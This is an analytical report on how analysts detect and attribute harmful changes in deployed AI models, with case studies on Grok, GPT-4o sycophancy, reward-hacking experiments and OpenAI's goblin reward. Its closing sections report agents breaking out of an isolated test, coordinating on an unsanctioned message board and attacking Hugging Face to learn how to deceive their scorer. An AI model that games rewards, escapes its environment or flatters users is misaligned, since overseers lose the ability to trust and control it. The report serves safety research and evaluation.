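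Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Even a good test would have had difficulty detecting them because so few requests were affected. Suppose misrouting doubled the chance of a bad answer from 5% to 10%. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall share of bad answers would rise from 5% to 5.04%, and testers would need about 4.7 million answers from before the fault and another 4.7 million from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 16% were misrouted, about 12,500 answers from each period would be enough. Neither sample size would help if the tests didn't pass through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

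Negative user reports spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing adjustment. Users had no reason to know about the adjustment, so the spike is much less likely to be a reaction to an announcement. It could still include delayed reactions to the faults that had begun a few days earlier. Anthropic did not connect the spike to the adjustment at the time because it had no clear way to match reports to recent changes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

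Comparing complaints across platforms would have been useful. Misrouting reached 16% on Anthropic's own service, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If customers of all three are equally likely to report faults, misrouting should have increased complaints mainly on Anthropic's service.

We can learn less from the repairs than from the spike. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic withdrew the faulty configuration, corrected the routing and reversed the token-selection change within about two weeks. The token-selection reversal was a precaution, as Anthropic had failed to reproduce the compiler bug on that model. Because the repairs came so close together, an improvement by mid-September could not show which of the three faults had mattered most.

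### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and added obsolete instructions to Grok's input. xAI ran ablations and singled out three of these instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

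According to the copy of the statement at *Groks instructies*, xAI disabled the account at 3:13 pm on 8 July, deleted the instructions and then simulated the threads that had triggered the abuse to confirm the fix. This is a good design because it combines a short period with a known start and end, a test of individual lines and a rerun without them. The mechanism is also plausible, since prompts alone can change Grok's answers considerably. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API under system prompts from different dates. By the 11 July version, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. The experiment did not test whether the three blamed lines produce praise for Hitler.

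The rest of the account depends on xAI's word, because xAI published neither the results of the ablations nor logs showing when the update started. Outsiders cannot confirm that the weights stayed the same or that no other service using Grok was affected. A fault in the instructions also does not rule out the model as a cause, since another model given the same lines might have refused to praise Hitler. The abuse may have required both the instructions and the model, as with the assistant's weights and memory feature.

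A change made over the preceding weekend is a serious alternative explanation for the abuse. On 4 July Elon Musk, who owns xAI, announced that Grok had been significantly improved. Over the same weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that by the morning of 8 July users were already complaining about the effect of those public instructions. The effects of a weekend change and one made late on Monday night would be hard to separate with daily counts. Hourly counts might separate them, because a wave of abuse that began before 11 pm on 7 July would contradict xAI's account.

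The end of the episode doesn't show which explanation is right either. After the posts, xAI also removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's instructions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, and it launched Grok 4 that same week. On 15 July, xAI brought back an earlier prompt containing such a permission. This was an accidental rechallenge of the rival explanation, but the result would be hard to interpret because the model had changed too.

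Exposure also rose during the episode. xAI said it disabled Grok because of increased abusive use, so some users were probably provoking it once the early posts had spread. A count of offensive replies over the 16 hours would reflect both the instructions and the attention those posts drew.

There is little independent data on the episode. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. In July they sampled about 150 conversations every six hours, half their usual maximum, which would give only about 400 for the whole episode. They also warn that moderators may have deleted the worst replies before collection. Their automated detector found no identity attacks in Grok's replies over the seven months, even though the period includes 8 July. An analyst who relied on this dataset could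 conclude that nothing unusual had happened.

The name "MechaHitler" also reappeared after xAI removed the instructions it had blamed. In a further statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 15 July, xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the viral story about its earlier posts. In a database that recorded only the name, this would have looked like the same failure and like evidence that the rollback had not worked.

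## Sampling outputs and re-running old conversations

An analyst who has a system's outputs doesn't depend on other people to notice a harm, report it and describe it correctly. The analyst can read a random sample of the outputs, or run the same stored conversations through an old and a new version of the system and compare the replies. For example, anyone who read Grok's replies could have told its abuse on 8 July apart from its later repetition of a news story, which would have been impossible from a record that gave only the name "MechaHitler".

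### How many outputs to read

If an analyst reads n randomly chosen outputs and finds k harmful ones, the estimated harm rate is

r = k/n, with a standard error of about √k/n.

The relative error in the estimated rate of harm is about 1/√k, where k is the number of harmful outputs found, so precision depends on k rather than on how many outputs the analyst reads. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, an analyst who reads 10,000 has a 37% chance of finding none, and needs to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Estimating the rate to within 20% either way takes about 96 harmful outputs, which means reading nearly a million outputs.

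To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from r₁ to r₂ at the 5% significance level, the analyst needs about

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

outputs from each version. For a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, that is 235,000 from each, or 470,000 in all. At a minute per output, one person would need about four working years. If the old rate is already known precisely, about 120,000 outputs from the new version are enough.

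A classifier can do most of this reading. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, and people read everything it flags. It then has to process about 260,000 outputs from each version, slightly more than before because it misses some harmful ones, but people have to read only about 600.

As in the study of scheming posts, the comparison fails if the classifier's error rates change, for example because the new model does harm in ways the classifier doesn't recognise. People should therefore also read some of the outputs that the classifier passed, but a simple random sample of these is a weak check. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, the classifier could still be missing harm in as many as one output in 1,000, which is ten times the rate they are trying to measure. It is better to read more of the outputs about which the classifier was unsure,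 and to weight the results. If output i had a probability πᵢ of being chosen for reading, and yᵢ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, the estimate is

r = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the total number of outputs and the sum covers those that people read. A harmful output from a group of which they read a tenth counts as ten. One from a group of which they read a thousandth counts as 1,000, so a single surprise there can change the whole estimate.

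### Grok's images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users could edit images on X with Grok in one click. Many users asked it to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) describes a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X from 29 December to 8 January. Software classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. With some manual review, the researchers also identified 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

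Sampling error is small for the larger figure, because a sample of 20,000 estimates a share of 65% to within 0.7 percentage points. For the images of children, the 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. The classifier is a bigger source of uncertainty. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that it flags, was 95%. If it made equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, they would cancel out. If its errors were all of one kind, the true share could be as low as 59% (all false positives) or as high as 72% (all false negatives).

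The count also depends on the center's definition, which covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The center did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not say how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, noted that adult content creators seemed to be behind a sizeable part of the visible feed, and some of them may have wanted the images. Yet the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a single entry in its incident monitor, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* quotes Musk as saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images", a narrower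 denial that is compatible with thousands of images of children in swimwear.

Two other groups made their own estimates. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used two AI models to classify images for the *New York Times* and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, used a Google model for the research group AI Forensics and checked 100 images by hand.

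| | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

The estimates are closer than they appear in the last column. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's images, so about 43% of all the images showed a woman dressed that way, which is close to the newspaper's 41%. But Bouchaud does not describe the collection as random. Only 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images, so a few heavy users could also have shifted the result.

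These totals could not have come from complaints, because a woman can complain only if she sees the image, and a thousand people may complain about the same one. The samples also help to show the launch's effect. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. If the newspaper and the center counted the same images, the difference between their totals implies roughly 60,000 to 110,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December. That is at least twice the daily number in the week before, but far below the half million or so a day that followed Musk's posts, so the editing feature and the publicity probably both contributed to the increase.

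None of the three studies gives a separate share of sexualised images before the launch, so we can't tell whether Grok's images became more likely to be harmful or Grok just made 14 times as many. Bouchaud's images come from four days on either side of the launch, so sorting them by date would give a first answer. If the share didn't change, the rate per image would hide any harm the launch did, as in the hospital example.

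The later fall is harder to explain. On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation to paying users. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, which suggested that X had introduced some safeguards. That same week, regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. The number of complaints or news stories might well have risen while the share of such images fell.

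But the users had also changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and almost all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' images had always shown people in minimal attire, and 65% of everyone else's had, the earlier average would have been 53% and the restriction alone would explain the fall. AI Forensics could test this by looking only at verified users' images from December.

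### Replaying old conversations

Replaying old conversations through two versions of a system removes the effect of changes in users, because both versions answer the same messages. It also doesn't depend on anyone reporting incidents. If the same grader judges both sets of replies, its errors affect both versions in the same way, unless one version's replies are harder to judge.

Replay can require fewer conversations than two separate samples. Suppose the harm rate doubles from 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example, and every conversation that went wrong with the old version also goes wrong with the new one. The analyst then needs about 80,000 conversations instead of 235,000 from each version, because only conversations with different outcomes provide evidence of a change. If the two versions fail in entirely different conversations, the analyst still needs to replay about 235,000.

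The largest published test comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they graded real conversations with it the same way. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

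| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. The error was much larger for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and also got the direction of change wrong.

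For disallowed content such as hate and violence, replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted seven. In three of their six failures, the usual tests had found no extremist replies from either model and so predicted no change. Of all 27 changes, including smaller ones, replay got 20 right and the usual tests got 16.

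Replay did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, it was closer for 8, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. OpenAI's summary also calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, which needs qualifying. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved their method after the release, and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes.

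Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a company with its own model and logs can therefore mistake a fault in its replay software for a change in the model.

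### Separating the version from its users

The same comparisons can help to attribute a change after a release. Write r(B on A) for the harm rate when model B answers conversations from model A's time in use. Then

r(B on B) / r(A on A) = [r(B on A) / r(A on A)] × [r(B on B) / r(B on A)].

The first factor on the right measures the effect of the new version on the old conversations. The second measures the effect of the change in conversations.

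The real rate of hateful replies rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1. Re-running GPT-5's conversations produced rates of 12.2 with GPT-5 and 20.2 with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 seems to have had a rate of 37.9 on its own conversations, although the table doesn't explicitly label which conversations were used. If that reading is right, the new version multiplied the rate by 1.7, and the change in conversations multiplied it by another 1.9. Comparing only the real rates before and after the release would have attributed both increases to the model.

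The second factor reflects more than who used the product and why, because GPT-5.1's conversations contain its own earlier replies, which may have encouraged users to continue in the same direction. Usage can also shift without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though system prompt updates may have caused some of that variation.

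### What replay leaves out

A replay stops after one new reply, so it cannot show what the user would have said next. A warmer model might lead someone to confide more, and the harm might come 50 messages later. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but the real rate of emotional reliance was three times their forecast. Replay is also poorly suited to testing the invented assistant's memory feature, because conversations from before the launch contain no stored notes. An engineer would have to reconstruct the notes the feature would have made.

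Agents are harder to re-run because the files and websites they acted on have since changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, showing a third model a real session and a simulated one and asking which was real. At first, the third model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model had a copy of the code, the original session and other aids.

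Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, but replay seems to reduce this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. This is good evidence that replayed chats look ordinary to the model, but it would be less reassuring for an agent that could check whether its tools were real.

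The stored conversations are also an incomplete sample, because the study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People discussing something painful may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat. Replays are also likely to miss very rare harms. A million replays have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

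### Has the model changed?

Outsiders usually have no logs, but they can send a service the same questions on different dates. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of their study, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

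Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All the numbers in the test were prime. The March version had nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version that it was not, so neither result showed much skill at mathematics. The June version had also added formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. A change in behaviour can injure someone even if the model's abilities are intact, but a test that uses only one kind of case can make such a change look like a loss of ability.

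Some newer tests check only whether the service still gives the same distribution of answers. The analyst sends each prompt several times on two dates, then measures whether answers from the same date are more alike than answers from different dates. Shuffling the dates among the answers many times shows how large a difference chance would produce. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this approach to compare commercial services with the Llama weights that Meta had published. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration 77% of the time, and 11 of the 31 services differed from the published model. If a service reveals the probabilities of possible next tokens, an analyst can also look for small shifts in these probabilities before the answers visibly change.

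Such a test doesn't show whether the company changed the weights, the system prompt or the serving software, or whether the change did any harm. It also needs answers from before the change. An outsider who starts testing only after complaints appear may find that the company has already withdrawn the old version, so it makes sense to store answers to a fixed set of prompts every week.

### Working without the company's logs

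Outsiders can also replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The rates of misbehaviour in these replies differed from the rates in real use by a factor of about three on average, so an outsider using this method can't tell whether a real rate has doubled.

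Comparing two models on the same public conversations should be more reliable, since some of the errors will affect both. But in the larger study by Williams and colleagues, comparisons using WildChat correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Public conversations are least reliable for agents, and Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agentic work as for the rest. People who know their chats will become public may also avoid the subjects where a chatbot could hurt them most.

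Only OpenAI could measure these errors, because only it had the real rates. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies, but they had no real rates for the other companies' models. They acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge, also an OpenAI model, gave almost the same ranking. They recommend that companies check public collections against their private data. Outsiders would then know how far to trust a replay without seeing anyone's private conversations.

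Outsiders can randomly sample a system's outputs mainly when it publishes them, as Grok does on X. Even then, access can depend on the company. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's research into such images. Public posts also cover only part of what Grok produces. Conger and colleagues note that X's January restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. If users moved there, the share of sexualised images on X would have fallen without an equal fall in the number that Grok made.

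## Tracing a harm to a part of training

Replay can show that a new version of a model does more harm than the old one, but not why. A new version usually combines many training changes, most of which the developer would like to keep, so somebody has to find out which changes caused the increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI withdrew its April update to GPT-4o, it knew that the new version was worse but could only tentatively explain why. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately before combining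 them into one release. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it decided to trust the positive results.

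The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a quick way to counter a fault in the weights, so even if it worked, that would not show that the old prompt had caused the fault.

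The update as a whole probably made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had both versions to compare and states the change as a fact, though it published no measurements. It also hadn't publicised the update, which it expected to be subtle, so an announcement is unlikely to have prompted the complaints.

The explanation is much less certain, and OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". The company believes its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy and that the changes together weakened that signal's influence. User ratings probably contributed because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

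A small shift in weighting could do this. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. Raising their share to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's account includes no test of which change caused the sycophancy, such as repeating the training without user ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually, but this doesn't show that the changes did harm only in combination. The tests did not measure sycophancy, so one change could have caused all of it without anyone noticing. The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward was training the model to earn. If OpenAI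 kept the models on which it tried each change separately, it could test them for sycophancy without further training.

### Comparing saved checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. To find out when a behaviour arose, an analyst can run the same test on each checkpoint, with the same system prompt and settings, and look for the point where the results change. If the behaviour persists once it appears, the analyst can start with the middle checkpoint and halve the remaining range with each test, so 64 checkpoints need only about six tests.

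*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model almost never complied with harmful requests. After the next stage, it complied about 7% of the time when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Without such an instruction, it still refused. The fault therefore arose in the later stage, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better.

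Testing checkpoints can identify the stretch of training in which a behaviour appeared. This is most informative when each stage uses different data. It would be less informative for GPT-4o, because OpenAI combines several rewards in reinforcement learning, and the tests might show that flattery increased but not which reward caused it. If no checkpoint shows the behaviour, the cause may lie in deployment, or the test may have failed to provoke it.

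### Retraining without one ingredient

A more direct test is to repeat the training with one part removed and everything else unchanged. Researchers have used this method to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

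Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning whatever output a test expected, and its prompt included hints about both tricks. They then measured wider misbehaviour with a score that combined ten components, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

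Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. On its own, this is weak evidence that learning to cheat caused the wider misbehaviour, because those runs may have differed in other ways. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed, and these models misbehaved less. This is much better evidence because the researchers chose which runs could cheat.

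In another variation, the model could still cheat but was told in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but their misbehaviour scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat. The harm therefore depended on how the training presented the cheating as well as on the reward for it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same.

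Jose and Stastny then tried to provide this protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers to questions about reward hacking became more favourable. But after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. An engineer who judged the documents by the model's stated opinions would therefore have wrongly expected less misbehaviour.

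One retraining is rarely enough, because scores vary between runs. The five runs without the documents had the same set-up, yet their scores differed by up to 0.11, so a drop of 0.1 after removing a part of training could easily be chance. With two runs of each version, chance alone would put both altered runs below both originals one time in six. With three runs of each, all the altered runs would fall below all the originals by chance one time in 20. With five runs of one version and four of the other, the chance is one in 126, which matches the p-value of 0.008 that Jose and Stastny report.

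Repeated runs are expensive. OpenAI would need 12 training runs to test removing each of the three main ingredients of the GPT-4o update in turn, with three runs of each reduced version and three of the full combination. Testing all eight combinations three times each would take 24. The engineers would also have to decide what replaces a missing ingredient, because removing one reward gives the others more weight.

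If removing an ingredient makes the harm disappear, that ingredient was necessary for the harm in this training set-up, although others may have been necessary too, as with the assistant's new weights and memory feature. If the harm remains, the ingredient may still be able to cause it. Suppose user ratings and fresher data could each have made GPT-4o sycophantic on their own. Removing only one would not remove the sycophancy, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither could cause it.

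A fix that seems to work can also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. OLMo 2's fault had such a trigger, and a safety test that used harmful requests without formatting instructions would have missed the fault.

### Smaller stand-ins

Developers can experiment with less computing by using a smaller model or a shorter training run. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth as much as one with 70 billion trained on the same data.

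The engineers should first train the stand-in with every ingredient and check that it develops the fault. If it doesn't, removing ingredients from it cannot explain the fault in the larger model. If it does, and a stand-in trained without one ingredient lacks the fault, the engineers have shown that this ingredient can cause such a fault. They still have to show that it did so in the larger model, ideally by repeating only the most informative comparison at full size.

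Experiments on stand-in models can give conflicting results. Jose and Stastny note that another group that also reproduced Anthropic's experiment with open models found no measurable benefit from telling the model that cheating was acceptable. A company that relied on only one of these replications could reach the wrong conclusion about its own model. The fault in OLMo 2 was more consistent across model sizes, and Xiao and Aranguri found it in both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions.

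### Estimating the influence of training examples

Analysts can test a few parts of training by retraining the model, but they can't practically test every example this way. OLMo 2's preference data alone contained 378,341 pairs of answers. Influence estimates rank the examples by how much each probably contributed to a behaviour, so the analyst knows which to remove first.

Xiao and Aranguri based their ranking on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For a prompt p that the earlier checkpoint answered with r₀ and the later one with r₁, they ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and took the difference between the average activations:

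v = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀).

They averaged v over 150 prompts that showed the fault. For each training pair, with prompt q, preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, they calculated

d = a(q, r⁺) − a(q, r⁻).

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two differences,

score = (v · d) / (|v| |d|).

A score near 1 means training on the pair should push the model in the direction its behaviour changed, while a negative score means training on it should push the model the opposite way.

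Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing. Comparing gradients, the adjustments that each example would make to the weights, cost about $320, and having a language model judge every pair cost about $500. These figures exclude the retraining needed to check a ranking. That retraining was expensive enough that Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour thoroughly.

They removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, and repeated the DPO stage. The rate of harmful answers fell by about 63%, to 2.9%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by the other methods reduced the rate less, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data. Many of the pairs responsible were mislabeled, with the preferred answer complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. An automated process had collected answers from 20 models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and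 nobody had intended to reward compliance with harmful requests.

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. This makes swapping the better repair, but not better evidence of the cause, because the swapped pairs actively train the model to refuse.

A high score alone shows only that an example resembles the change in behaviour. Retraining without the 30,000 pairs showed that together they caused much of the fault, but not which individual pairs mattered. More than a third of the fault remained, so a low score doesn't rule out an example as a cause.

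An analyst can also look for patterns across a dataset. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. They suspect that such faults arise when a surface feature of the training data, such as the form of a question, happens to go with a particular kind of answer. In Tülu 3, an open model, they traced similar faults to features of the fine-tuning data, then tested the link by removing data. Anyone can find such faults in a closed model by questioning it, but tracing them this way requires the training data.

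### A reward that favoured goblins

Reinforcement learning doesn't use a fixed set of good answers, so an analyst has to find out which kinds of answer were rewarded. OpenAI did this after its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with GPT-5.4.

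Investigators found that "Nerdy", an optional personality, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, so this concentration alone did not show that training was responsible.

The investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. They also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, and that training later models on earlier models' answers may have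 reinforced it.

This is a stronger case than the one against user ratings in GPT-4o, because OpenAI measured what the suspected reward favoured. But OpenAI gives no results from a run without that reward, so the parallel rise could also have come from another part of training that made creature words more common everywhere. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If mentions of goblins become rare in later models, the two changes together will have worked, but it will be unclear how much each contributed.

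Mentions of goblins also fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which was a deployment change. If its users' conversations had then mentioned goblins at the same rate as everyone else's, the total would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the weights. GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. The habit therefore did not require the Nerdy prompt.

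### Comparing the internal features of two models

The methods above start from a known behaviour, but comparing the internals of two versions of a model can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. An analyst runs the same texts through both versions and breaks down their activations into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas or styles. The analyst then looks for features that have become stronger or weaker, reads the texts that activate them, and strengthens or suppresses each one to see whether the behaviour changes. This requires access to both sets of weights and much human interpretation, but the models themselves don't need retraining.

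Xiao and Aranguri first found OLMo 2's fault with a simpler comparison. They calculated how the two checkpoints' answers differed on a random sample of real users' prompts, expressed each difference in the earlier checkpoint's activations, and grouped the prompts by which training pairs pushed in the same direction. In one group the model put section titles in bold, in another it gave longer replies to greetings, and in a third it complied with harmful requests. A similar comparison of the two GPT-4o versions might have revealed the flattery even though OpenAI had no test for it.

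If suppressing a feature removes the behaviour, the feature is part of how the model produces it, but the analyst still has to find out which training data or reward strengthened the feature. Failing to find a changed feature proves little, because the method may have divided the activations in a way that misses the relevant pattern. A method that succeeds in the laboratory may not work as well on commercial models. Xiao and Aranguri cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault leaves unusually obvious internal traces, which make the fault easier to find than in a model with broad commercial training.

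### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators had far more detailed records of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face than the public has of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the agents involved in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet and one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an unsanctioned message board.

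The transcripts provided evidence of the agents' motive that a list of their actions could not. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the required answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI had set up no such check, so nobody could have worked out this motive from the actual scoring rules.

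In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI instead describes the motive as finding or stealing solutions to the tasks. METR had not seen that report before publication. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they suggest different precautions. Hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents looking for information about the scorer.

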